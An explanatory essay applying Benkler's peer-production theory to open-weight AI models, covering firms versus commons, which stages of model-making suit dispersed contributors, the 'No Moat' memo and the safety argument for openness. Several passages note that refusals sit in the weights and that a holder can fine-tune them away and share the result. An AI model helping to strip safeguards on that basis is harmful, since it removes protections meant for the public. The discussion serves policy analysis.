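# Open-weight AI models as peer production: whether dispersed contributors change the case for releasing weights

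## What open weights and peer production are

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, change it and share the changed version. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and outsiders use it by sending requests and getting answers back. The models behind Claude, and the best ones behind ChatGPT, are closed.

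Developers released weights long before anyone withheld them. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. OpenAI broke with it in 2019 by withholding its text model GPT-2, partly for fear of spam, but released the weights nine months later. Closed models became more common as the commercial prospects grew. At Christmas 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of an unexpectedly strong model, and 33 days later the chip maker NVIDIA lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value, at least temporarily.

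In December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the strongest American one is Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo about six. Most of the other leading open-weight families are also Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models. The best open-weight model from outside China and the United States is Large 4, from the French company Mistral, though *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) places it behind several Chinese models.

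### What is in the weights, and what their holder can do

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its architecture, the layout of the calculation, fits in a modest amount of code, and its weights are the billions of numbers that fill in that layout. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as values that a model learns in training and that, laid over the architecture, turn an input into an output. All Things Open, discussing what "open source" could mean for AI, notes that programmers write source code as explicit instructions, whereas weights take their values from patterns in data. Nobody chooses the individual weights or can tell what one is for by looking at it.

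Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, they set the weights to random numbers and have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. At the largest laboratories, this occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it continues text more readily than it answers questions. Post-training uses smaller and more selective material, such as examples of good answers, ratings of competing answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. In this stage the model learns to follow instructions, work through problems, and refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, so people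 who can edit the weights can also change the refusals.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without an account and without the developer seeing the requests. The size of model they can run depends on their hardware. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), an analysis that NVIDIA supported financially, gives rough figures: a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory runs a model of about 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), one with 64 gigabytes runs a coding model of 30 billion, and a desk-side workstation runs a model of 106 billion. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's current model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally. Anyone can download such a model, but a person without the machines to run it would have to rent them.

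The holder can also change the model, and there are several ways of doing so:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use its own reports, and a hobbyist a few hundred pages of dialogue. The technique is the same one that developers use in post-training, so it can weaken what post-training put in as well as add to it.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one, often with no further training.
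- Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware at some cost in accuracy.

People modify a base model to make a derivative model. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small base model, has more than 1,700 public fine-tunes, according to AI World.

Some closed services also let customers fine-tune models, but only on the developer's servers and under its rules. The developer can keep logs, block requests, close accounts or retire the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and it can't recall the copy.

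Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. A developer asks a strong model many questions and uses the answers as training data. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its small open Gemma models from its closed Gemini models. Companies object when a competitor does it to their models, usually arguing that it breaks their terms of service. Open-weight models may therefore gain some of a closed model's capabilities even if the closed model's weights stay private.

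### Open weights are less than open source

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The maker must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the maker to release every raw dataset, since some data cannot lawfully be shared, but the maker must still describe any data it withholds.

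An open-weight release may contain only the weights and enough code to run them. Users of such a release can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

Most open models do not meet the full definition of open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Some developers do release more. The nonprofit laboratory Ai2, for example, publishes the pretraining text, training code, intermediate versions and logs for its Olmo models. But models with disclosed, available training data now make up a smaller share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that their share fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.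 That was the first year in which downloads of merely open-weight models overtook those of open-source ones.

Licences also vary, even within one family. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Such terms restrain only people who care about complying with them, and it is unclear how far courts would enforce them because, as RedMonk notes, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

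### Firms, markets and peer production

Any large piece of work requires deciding who does what. In a market, people decide based on prices, as when a builder takes the job that pays, while in a firm a manager decides. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree on terms and enforce them. When these transaction costs exceed the cost of running an organization, people form a firm instead.

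The legal scholar Yochai Benkler thought that free software was organized neither as a firm nor as a market. Programmers were building Linux, the operating-system core that Linus Torvalds began in 1991, and for the most part no boss had assigned them their tasks and no price had drawn them to one task over another. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, Benkler (2002) called this "commons-based peer production" and treated it as a third way of organizing work, in which people look over a shared stock of material and choose for themselves what to do with it. He expected it to do well because more people can try more things than any one firm's staff could, but he did not expect it to replace firms or markets, or to be more efficient in every case.

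Benkler's later chapter, *Peer Production and Cooperation*, gives a tighter definition with three parts. Contributors decide what needs doing as well as doing it. Their motives are mixed, and motives other than money are central. The right to manage the project does not come from owning it. On Wikipedia, for example, a person who notices that an article is missing can write it. Crowdsourcing is similar, but the main difference is that contributors do not decide what needs doing. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people earn small sums for jobs such as labelling images, the customer specifies each job beforehand and the worker only carries it out.

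Peer production can include paid work. Version 7.3 of Linux, from October 2026, had 3,021 developers, 807 of them contributing for the first time (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Many of them contributed as part of their jobs. For version 6.19, eight months earlier, *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) identified 227 employers whose staff had written changes. Intel's staff wrote 11.1% of the changes, while developers known to have no employer wrote 3.9%. For another 9.8%, the employer was unknown. Linux still counts as peer production on Benkler's definition because none of these companies owns the project in a way that lets it direct the others.

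Maintainers check contributions and combine the ones they accept into one product. This work is called integration, and it can become the bottleneck. During work on Linux 7.3, the maintainer Jakub Kicinski described the networking team as "completely overwhelmed" and guessed that a third to a half of the patches in one stream were minor changes driven by AI.

### Who does what in the open-weight world

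Four overlapping groups produce what a user of open-weight models ends up with. NVIDIA, for example, belongs to several of them.

Laboratories train the base models, and nearly all the important laboratories are companies. Their managers decide which training runs get the chips, as Coase would expect. Their reasons for releasing the weights are mostly commercial. NVIDIA sells more hardware when more people run models, and Alibaba wins customers for its cloud business. Chinese laboratories also have state backing, including a national fund of about $8 billion. A company's reasoning can change quickly. In late 2025 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away", and a year later Amazon released the weights of Ergo.

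Adapters turn base models into derivatives. Some are companies building a product, and many are individuals or loose online groups. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people made versions of it for particular artistic styles. Other adapters mainly compress and repackage models. Longpre and colleagues found that three community organizations that do this accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. They attributed each download to whoever uploaded the file, so a download of a compressed DeepSeek model counts toward the person who compressed it. Although the figure is good evidence that people want repackaged models, it doesn't reliably show who made them capable.

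A third group develops the tools and methods that everybody uses, such as vLLM, a free program for running models efficiently for many users at once. Another example is LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers, so the job can be done on a single graphics card. Software projects like vLLM are the closest thing in the field to Linux, because they have a common code base and maintainers who accept or reject changes. But closed laboratories can read the same papers and run the same code, so this work can improve open-weight models without narrowing the gap between them and closed ones.

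Finally there are the platforms, above all Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million models and can take a file down. Benkler distinguishes sites such as Yelp, whose owner keeps control of what users contribute, from projects whose contributors can leave and take the work with them. The editors of the travel guide Wikitravel did this when they fell out with its owner and started again as Wikivoyage. Model files with permissive licences are closer to the travel guide, because anyone who has a copy can host it somewhere else.

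A good patch to Linux becomes part of the next version for everyone, whereas a fine-tune of Qwen normally remains a separate file. Alibaba's employees decide what goes into the next Qwen. It is far from obvious whether thousands of derivatives add up to anything comparable to thousands of patches.

### Progress and safeguards are separate questions

Does peer production, whose pool of contributors isn't limited by any firm's hiring, explain how fast open-weight models improve? What does the answer mean for developer-held safeguards, the protections that work only while the developer controls access to the weights? A large and productive community of contributors wouldn't settle both questions, though people tend to argue about them together as if it would.

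Even if a few laboratories with enormous stocks of chips made almost all the improvements to models and everyone else added little, dispersed contributors could still matter greatly for safeguards. A single competent person can fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests and upload the result, which others can then use without having that skill.

Conversely, even if outsiders' tools and methods account for much of the progress, the loss of safeguards might be small. The developer may have left dangerous material out of the pretraining data, and outsiders may find it hard to put back. Or the protection that matters may lie outside the model, for example with companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. We would learn little from the number of contributors in either case. To judge the loss of safeguards, we need to know how much skill, data and computing it takes to undo a given protection,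 and how much more a person can do after undoing it than they could with existing models and tools.

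## Why an open pool of contributors can outproduce a firm

Benkler built his explanation of free software on Coase's explanation of firms. Both compare the costs of organizing the same work in different ways. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) started from a familiar fact that economists had not explained. In their models, prices move labour and materials to wherever they are most useful, but a workman in a factory moves from one department to another because somebody orders him to. In *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled that the puzzle also had a political side. Lenin had said that Russia's economy would run as one big factory, and many Western economists thought this impossible, yet the West had some very large factories of its own where managers planned the work.

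Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because an employment contract avoids many of the costs of using a market. Instead of bargaining separately over each piece of work, the employee agrees once, for a wage, to follow the employer's instructions within certain limits. The employer can then leave the details until later, which helps most when it can't yet tell what will need doing.

Coase thought that one giant firm doesn't do everything because management gets worse as it takes on more. Each additional transaction costs more to organize, and managers make more mistakes in allocating people and materials when they have more of them to allocate. So a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or having another firm organize it.

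Benkler added peer production to the comparison between markets and firms, arguing that it should appear wherever it organizes an activity more cheaply than either. He thought firms would make goods such as cars and shoes, but that peer production had two advantages for information goods such as software or an encyclopedia. He called these information gains and allocation gains.

### People know their own fit for a task

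Prices and managers both direct people's work, and both lose information about the people doing it. Prices are set for categories of work, so they miss differences among the people in each category. Benkler points out that law firms pay new graduates much the same starting salaries although the graduates vary widely in ability and motivation. Managers can use what a worker knows about her own talents and interests only if it reaches them in a form the organization recognizes. The problem is worst for creative work, because it is hard to describe in a contract beforehand and hard to monitor afterwards.

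In peer production, the person with the best information makes the decision. A programmer who has just been reading about memory errors sees one on a public list and fixes it that evening, though no manager would have known to ask her. Benkler's main point is that each task is more likely to reach someone who suits it at that moment, although having more contributors also helps.

Firms can capture some of this gain. Xerox used to have its field technicians repair photocopiers from manuals, assuming that its engineers had foreseen every fault. It then set up Eureka, a system where technicians posted problems that the manual didn't resolve, colleagues proposed fixes, and experienced technicians reviewed the fixes. Contributors got credit by name but no extra pay. Benkler counts Eureka as peer production inside a firm. A closed AI laboratory that lets its researchers choose their own projects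 presumably gets some of the same benefit, so the information gain alone doesn't distinguish an open community from a well-run company.

People also misjudge their own abilities, so a project needs some way to weed out poor contributions. Benkler expects such misjudgments to matter more when a task requires a rare skill, as with fixing a program, than when many people can do it and the only unknown is who has time, as with rating comments on a website.

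### Firms fence off people and materials

Even if everyone knows who is best at what, there is still a loss, because the best person for a job often works somewhere else. As the computer scientist Bill Joy remarked, most of the smartest people work for someone else. Suppose Anna is her firm's best employee for a job that uses the firm's own data, but Ben, at another firm, would do it better by some amount *m*. To get Ben onto the job, Anna's firm must hire him or his firm must license the data, and either takes negotiation. If the negotiation costs more than *m*, Anna does the work.

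Benkler generalizes this into an inequality. Let F1 and F2 be two firms, each with its own people and resources, and let P be what a set of people and resources produces. Then:

P(F1) + P(F2) < P(F1 + F2)

If pooling adds no overhead, everyone in the pool can at least keep doing what they did before, so output can't fall. It rises as soon as one person turns out to be better suited to work that was previously closed to them.

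Merging the two firms would remove the barrier between them just as well, as Benkler acknowledges, so the inequality alone supports one enormous company as much as it supports a commons. Coase's point that management deteriorates with size rules out the enormous company. Peer production avoids that problem to the extent that nobody has to manage the whole pool of contributors, though somebody still has to check their work.

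Pooling also multiplies the combinations that people can try. If two separate firms each have one person and one resource, there are two options, because each person can use only their own firm's resource. When the firms pool their people and resources, Benkler counts nine options, since either person or both can do the work, using either resource or both. Benkler doesn't give a general formula, but the same counting gives 49 options for three people and three resources, and more than a million for ten and ten. Most of those options are worthless, and ten people can't try a million things. The chances of a lucky match grow very fast with the size of the pool, but output may not grow as fast.

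### How much the best of a larger pool is worth

A made-up example illustrates the size of the allocation gain. Suppose that people's fit for a task follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the best-suited person in the pool always does it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how far above average that person will be. For a pool of *n* people, it is about (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column below converts this into output, arbitrarily assuming that the average person would produce 100 units and the standard deviation is 15.

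| People in the pool | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Output of the best person (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 173 |

Going from a firm of 100 to a pool of 10,000 raises the best person's output by about 15%. Expanding the pool another hundredfold, to a million, adds only about 10% more. The pseudonymous writer Gwern shows in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that the best of *n* people is on average no more than √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. To double that upper bound, a pool of 100 people would have to grow to 100 million.

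The example overstates the open pool's advantage, because firms don't hire at random. Suppose a firm's 100 employees average one standard deviation better than the people in the open pool and vary just as much. By the same formula, the pool then needs about 2,500 people to match the firm's best. If the employees are two standard deviations better, it needs roughly 170,000. Also, not everyone in a pool looks at every task. If only one person in a hundred notices a task, a pool of 10,000 supplies 100 candidates for it, which is no more than the firm has. The allocation gain therefore depends heavily on the information gain, because a large pool helps little if its members can't see what needs doing.

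In other respects, the example understates the pool's advantage. A firm picks the best of the same 100 people for every job, whereas the person in a large pool who is best at speeding up a graphics-card program is probably not the one who is best at finding errors in Swahili. A 15% improvement on each of thousands of different tasks would add up to a large gain. The bell curve is also a cautious choice. Benkler assumes that talent varies a lot but doesn't specify a distribution. If a few people are many times as productive as the rest, a larger pool has a much greater advantage. Under one standard heavy-tailed distribution (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), the best member of a pool a hundred times larger is ten times as good.

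Finally, the formula assumes that people are independent draws. Ten thousand people who learned from the same tutorials, or ten thousand copies of one AI agent, offer much less variety than ten thousand independent contributors would.

### Why people contribute, and what the work must look like

This argument assumes that people will choose to contribute. Benkler treats their reward as the sum of money, pleasure in the work, and social rewards such as the respect of their peers. Money doesn't always help. A dinner guest who offers the host a cheque instead of bringing wine probably won't be invited back. Some contributions are also so small that defining and paying for them would cost a firm more than they are worth. Volunteers can still make them. Tens of thousands of people spent a few minutes each marking craters on images of Mars for NASA, work that full-time scientists would normally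 have done.

Contributors may resent others profiting from their work. Volunteer moderators at the internet company AOL left when they began to realize that they were adding to the company's value. But free-software programmers mostly carried on while others made fortunes from their code, and Benkler leaves open when the resentment appears. The same question applies to open-weight models, because the company that owns the base model may earn money from what outsiders do with it, and so may its closed competitors. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, warn that community-made evaluations, tools, datasets and fine-tuning techniques often benefit the laboratories that train closed models.

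Whether small contributions add up depends on the work. Benkler gives three conditions that a project must meet, and his argument also requires a fourth, about equipment.

The work must be modular, meaning people can make its pieces independently and at different times. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* credits modularity for the Apache web server's success over rivals from Netscape and Microsoft. Apache's developers kept the core small and gave it a clean way to attach extensions, so anyone could add a feature without asking permission or waiting for the next release.

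Most pieces of the work must be small. Volunteers at Project Gutenberg, which turns old books into free electronic texts, typically passed whole books to one another for proofreading. A separate site, Distributed Proofreaders, let volunteers proofread one page at a time, and they got through thousands of pages a month. Larger jobs also help, for people who want them. Novels are poorly suited to this approach because chapters written by strangers rarely fit together as one book.

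Integration must take little effort, and projects check contributions in different ways. Linux relies on a hierarchy of maintainers, the discussion site Slashdot on users who rate comments, Wikipedia largely on shared norms, and the Mars project on averaging many people's marks. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, finds some such process in every successful case, and worries that a flood of AI-generated junk is undermining the social systems behind them. The worry follows from Benkler's condition, because if AI makes contributions easier to produce but no easier to check, integration takes up a larger share of the total effort. The overworked Linux networking maintainers may be an early case. But AI can also do some of the checking, and automation was one of Benkler's main hopes for keeping integration manageable.

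When combining contributions is expensive, whoever pays for it will want to own the result, which gives volunteers less reason to contribute.

Peer production needs equipment that is cheap and widely owned. For more than 150 years, publishing to a large audience took a printing press, a film studio or a broadcasting network, and their owners decided what to produce. Cheap networked computers changed that, and human creativity became the main scarce input. Benkler holds that even a very expensive or complicated project can suit peer production if it divides into small, separate pieces that are easy to put together. He measures expense in hours of human work, so this doesn't show that peer production can handle a model that costs a billion dollars. Thirty thousand people can split thousands of hours of work into evenings, mostly using their own computers. They can split a bill for chips and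 electricity only if each is willing to pay a share.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Benkler also saw drawbacks to a larger pool. It brings more messages to read, more coordination, and more people whose contributions do harm, through incompetence or malice. When a job needs steady, fairly standard effort more than unusual talent, paying someone to do it may work better.

Contributors who choose their own tasks will also duplicate one another's work. Benkler replied that much of the effort comes out of time people would otherwise have spent watching television, so society loses little when some of it is wasted. He also argued that duplication can be useful, because if one attempt fails another may succeed, and people who approach the same problem differently produce solutions to choose from. Both replies are weaker for AI, because duplicating a large training run wastes chip time that somebody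 else wanted, while duplicating an encyclopedia article wastes only an evening.

The most serious limit for AI is that the count of options depends on resources being nonrival. One person's use of text, code or a copied set of weights leaves it free for others, so a new contributor takes nothing away from the rest. Benkler writes that the effect "changes dramatically" when resources are rival. While Anna is using a cluster of chips, Ben has to wait. Pooling may still help to find the better user, but the two uses can no longer be added together.

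An open-weight model falls between these cases. Tan and colleagues call such models "impure public goods" because the weights are free to copy, but running them takes chips and energy. They compare them to a library whose books are free but which has grown so large that readers can't find anything without hiring a private guide.

In the earlier example, suppose that a task takes a large cluster and that only ten of the million people with the weights have one. The pool for this task then has ten members, and the best of them is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A firm with one cluster and 100 employees can expect its best employee to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if it hires no better than at random. Outsiders can rent chips, but somebody then has to pay for each attempt, and a person willing to give up an evening may not be willing to give up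 a month's salary. How much this matters depends on how far extra people can make up for missing chips, which economists study with production functions that treat researchers and computing power as separate inputs.

### Which stages of making a model fit the conditions

Benkler wrote in 2002, long before large language models existed, so applying his conditions to them yields predictions rather than findings. The prediction for pretraining, for example, would be wrong if scattered volunteers trained a base model that rivalled the best from the large companies.

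| Stage | Separate, small pieces? | Who checks and combines them? | What a contributor needs | Predicted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Yes | Project maintainers | Usually an ordinary computer | Good |
| Evaluation | Yes | Whoever runs the test, partly by automation | Access to a running model | Good |
| Adaptation | Yes | Often nobody | One graphics card for small models | Good for variety, poor for one improving model |
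| Post-training | The examples, yes; the training run, much less | The laboratory | Little for examples, many chips for a large run | Mixed |
| Pretraining | The data, yes; the training run, hardly | The laboratory | Thousands of chips | Poor |

Tools should suit peer production best because they are software, the case Benkler started from. A programmer can fix one function in a program for running models without understanding the rest, and automated tests catch many mistakes before a maintainer reviews the change. The main exception is code for very large clusters, which few outsiders can test.

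Evaluation looks nearly as promising. Each test question or report of a strange answer is small and independent of the others. People who use a model for different things also tend to find different faults, so a varied pool of contributors helps here more than almost anywhere else. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) describes this kind of work, in which many people probe a model separately and collectively map how it behaves and where it fails. Someone still has to throw out badly written questions and false alarms. Running a large model thousands of times also costs money, and Tan and colleagues note that research funders pay for this much less often than for training.

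Adaptation meets three of the four conditions, at least for small models. Someone who wants a model for Welsh legal documents knows the documents, can choose the job without asking anybody, and may need only one graphics card. The missing condition is integration, since most derivatives stay separate. A participant in the study just mentioned described small fine-tuning add-ons and model merging as attempts to "emulate" modularity. The word seems right, because two sets of changed weights may interfere in ways that nobody can predict by looking at them, whereas changes to different parts of a program usually work together or fail in a way that a programmer can trace.

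Benkler had already noticed that some peer production doesn't require combining people's contributions. People put up websites on subjects they cared about, and many were satisfied whether or not the pages added up to a great library. Model derivatives may be closer to the early Web than to Linux. If so, dispersed contributors should produce enormous variety and meet needs that no company would serve, without improving the base model. It would improve only if someone, usually the company that owns it, collected the useful changes and trained them into the next version. In a later chapter, *Peer Production and Cooperation*, Benkler treats peer production on a firm's own platform as a variant in which the firm keeps its property rights but gives contributors some of the freedom of a commons, and he warns that the firm's control creates tensions.

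Post-training involves small tasks that many people can share and a training run that is much harder to divide. Writing a good example, comparing two answers or devising a problem with a checkable solution takes minutes or hours, and a specialist in an obscure field may do it better than anyone at the laboratory. For the training run, somebody has to choose the data mixture and pay for the chips, and a change that improves mathematics may make the model worse at something else. A closed service has another advantage, because its developer can see users' questions and ratings in one place. Tan and colleagues point out that for an open-weight model, these records can end up scattered among everyone who hosts a copy. They add that developers often keep their post-training data and methods private even when they release the weights, so outsiders may not know what they are trying to improve.

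Pretraining fits Benkler's conditions for peer production worst. Each step of a run adjusts all the weights together, so contributors can't each produce a few million weights separately. The equipment is also very expensive and scarce. According to Hugging Face's *Compute Focus*, the field was more open to individuals and small organizations when people could train a leading model on ordinary local computers. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Outsiders can collect and clean text for pretraining and test ideas on small models. Under Benkler's conditions, though, the full run is a job for a firm or a government unless someone finds a way to divide it among many smaller machines.

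A firm can still give its model away. Competing companies can then learn from one another's releases, which economists call collective invention, and everyone else gets a free input they could never have made themselves. But contributors depend on the firm for the next model, and as Tan and colleagues observe, a company can stop releasing models whenever it likes.

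## The case that open contribution drives progress and safety

If Benkler's conditions are a good guide, outsiders should produce many variants of a base model and do little to improve the base model itself. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, told colleagues in a memo to expect far more. Sernau wrote that outsiders working with a small leaked model were already "lapping" Google. Fortune (2023) reported that the memo circulated inside the company in early April 2023. It leaked a month later, and Patel and Ahmad (2023), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They added that they disagreed with it. Investors use "moat" to mean a lasting advantage that competitors can't copy.

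### The "No Moat" memo

The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in early March 2023. Within ten days someone had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized hobbyist computer. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the programmer Eric Wang published code for doing the same fine-tuning in hours on one graphics card. A Berkeley team then spent about $100 training a chatbot, Koala. In more than half of comparisons with ChatGPT, users either preferred Koala or had no preference, though ChatGPT did slightly better overall.

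Sernau's main argument was that such gains would accumulate. Wang's code used LoRA, which adds a small set of numbers that takes little computing power to train. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA update to it is the product of two thin tables, which at a typical setting (rank 8) hold 65,536 numbers between them, or 256 times fewer. One such update can change the table in only eight independent directions, but updates add, so 512 of them could in principle cover all 4,096. One person could teach the model to follow instructions, the next could add dialogue and a third the use of tools, without anyone paying for a full training run. A laboratory that trained a new giant model from scratch would discard these improvements. The arithmetic shows that small changes can add up to a large one, but not that later contributors will leave the earlier improvements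 intact.

In the memo, Sernau also called Google's control over how its models were used "a fiction", because anyone who wanted an unrestricted model could pick a free one.

Sernau expected open models to "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance. Open models have since come much closer to closed models but have not overtaken them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also from SemiAnalysis, divided the period since 2022 into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. It took more than a year in the first era, 8.5 months in the second, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the third, which began with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. They conclude that the time halves with each era, although the pattern is less neat if the third era begins with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which open models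 took six months to pass. Closed laboratories also keep improving their models. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, writes in Interconnects that they are in "perpetual catch-up".

The memo was less accurate about who would catch up. The models that closed these gaps came from companies that could pay for their own large training runs, including Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Sernau had also asked who would pay for a restricted product if a free one was as good. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025. They still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own set of tests.

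Zemlin (2025), who heads the Linux Foundation, takes a more favorable view of the record in *We Have No Moat*. Zemlin cites the response to OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that answers questions by searching the web and analyzing what it finds. Hugging Face released an open version a day later, and five other groups produced their own. Zemlin acknowledges that Hugging Face's version was not yet comparable to OpenAI's. The episode still fits Benkler's conditions, because much of what people reproduced was the software around the model.

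### Modular design matters more than the licence

The publisher Tim O'Reilly also looks for outside contribution mainly in the software around the model. In 2004 he coined the phrase "architecture of participation" for designs that let strangers extend a program without asking permission. A program's licence alone doesn't determine whether outsiders can contribute. AT&T owned Unix, yet many people improved it together because it consisted of small tools with a standard way to connect them. OpenOffice was open source but came as one large block, and it never attracted much of a community.

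For AI, O'Reilly regards open weights as "table stakes", the minimum needed to take part. Most of the activity is in the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and files. Addy Osmani, who runs a conference with O'Reilly, reports that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights", but that the same people constantly rewrite their harnesses. Users of Pi, an open harness, keep sending its author, Mario Zechner, patches to rename the "/quit" command "/exit". Zechner rejects them and tells people to have Pi make the change in their own copy. Because nobody has to integrate these changes, Pi avoids the bottleneck that troubles Linux's maintainers, but the improvements aren't shared.

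O'Reilly thinks the big laboratories are closing off options for outside developers, the same mistake Netscape and Microsoft made with web servers. Bill Joy's remark about the smartest people working for someone else applies here. But much of the participation O'Reilly describes works just as well with a closed model. For example, he praises the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic itself created as an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The argument for open weights in particular comes from the developer Drew Breunig, whom O'Reilly quotes as observing that with each new version, the laboratories move more of a product's behaviour out of the editable layers and into the weights. If that continues, outsiders who can't change the weights will have less and less to work on.

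### Laboratories as the contributors

None of this answers the objection that training a frontier model costs too much for volunteers. Kevin Gee, who writes a newsletter for investors, addresses it directly in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (2026). He adopts the programmer Eric Raymond's word for open development, a "bazaar", and accepts that a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

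But Gee argues that the proper comparison is between one company's experiments and those of several companies that publish what they find, rather than between one huge training run and many small contributions. Closed and open-weight laboratories each run hundreds of experiments and choose among them. Gee counts five Chinese laboratories and Mistral among the companies that publish. People at one company share training code, habits and ideas about what is interesting, which limits what they try, while companies in different circumstances try different things. DeepSeek was short of the best chips and had to find ways to train with less computing, which Gee says the rest of the industry adopted.

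A made-up calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the value of an experiment follows a bell curve, and that half of the variance comes from the laboratory's shared approach and half from the experiment itself. The best of 600 experiments at one average laboratory is then about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If six laboratories run the 600 experiments between them, the best is about 2.7 above it. The single laboratory would need more than 10,000 experiments to do as well. If the shared approach accounts for only a tenth of the variance, the best is about 3.0 with six laboratories and 2.9 with one, so the advantage nearly vanishes. Gee's argument therefore holds only if the open laboratories differ in ways that affect their results. They differ less to the extent that they all distil the same closed models or copy one another's designs.

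Closed laboratories can read what open ones publish, which is a harder problem for the argument. A closed laboratory has its own secrets plus everything in the common pool, while an open one has only the pool and its own unpublished work. Gee grants that closed laboratories draw on the pool but says they do so with a lag. The strength of this reply depends on how long the lag is, which Gee does not measure. A well-staffed company could presumably test a published method within weeks.

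Gee's argument also replaces Benkler's contributors, who were individuals choosing their own tasks, with companies whose managers assign the work. These companies share knowledge but keep their staff and chips within the firm boundaries that Benkler wanted to remove. The argument may well be right about progress, but it would make open-weight AI a case of collective invention among firms, and it gives little reason to think that the number of people downloading a model affects how good the next one is.

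### The safety argument

The best-known statement of the safety case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published on July 24, 2026, while the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Its signatories write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", which goes further than saying that the benefits of open weights outweigh the dangers.

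They give three reasons, one of which is outside inspection. Raymond wrote of free software that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The signatories apply this to models, arguing that a broad community can examine how a model behaves, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites experience with software, where it says "transparency has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". It adds that openness alone doesn't guarantee trust, and that somebody still has to do the testing.

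Researchers who hold a model's weights can do things that a closed service usually prevents, such as recording the calculations inside the model or fine-tuning it to see what it could be made to do. The comparison with software is weaker for repairs, because nobody can pick out the faulty weights and rewrite them like a faulty line of code. The usual remedy is more training, and people who prefer the old copy can keep it.

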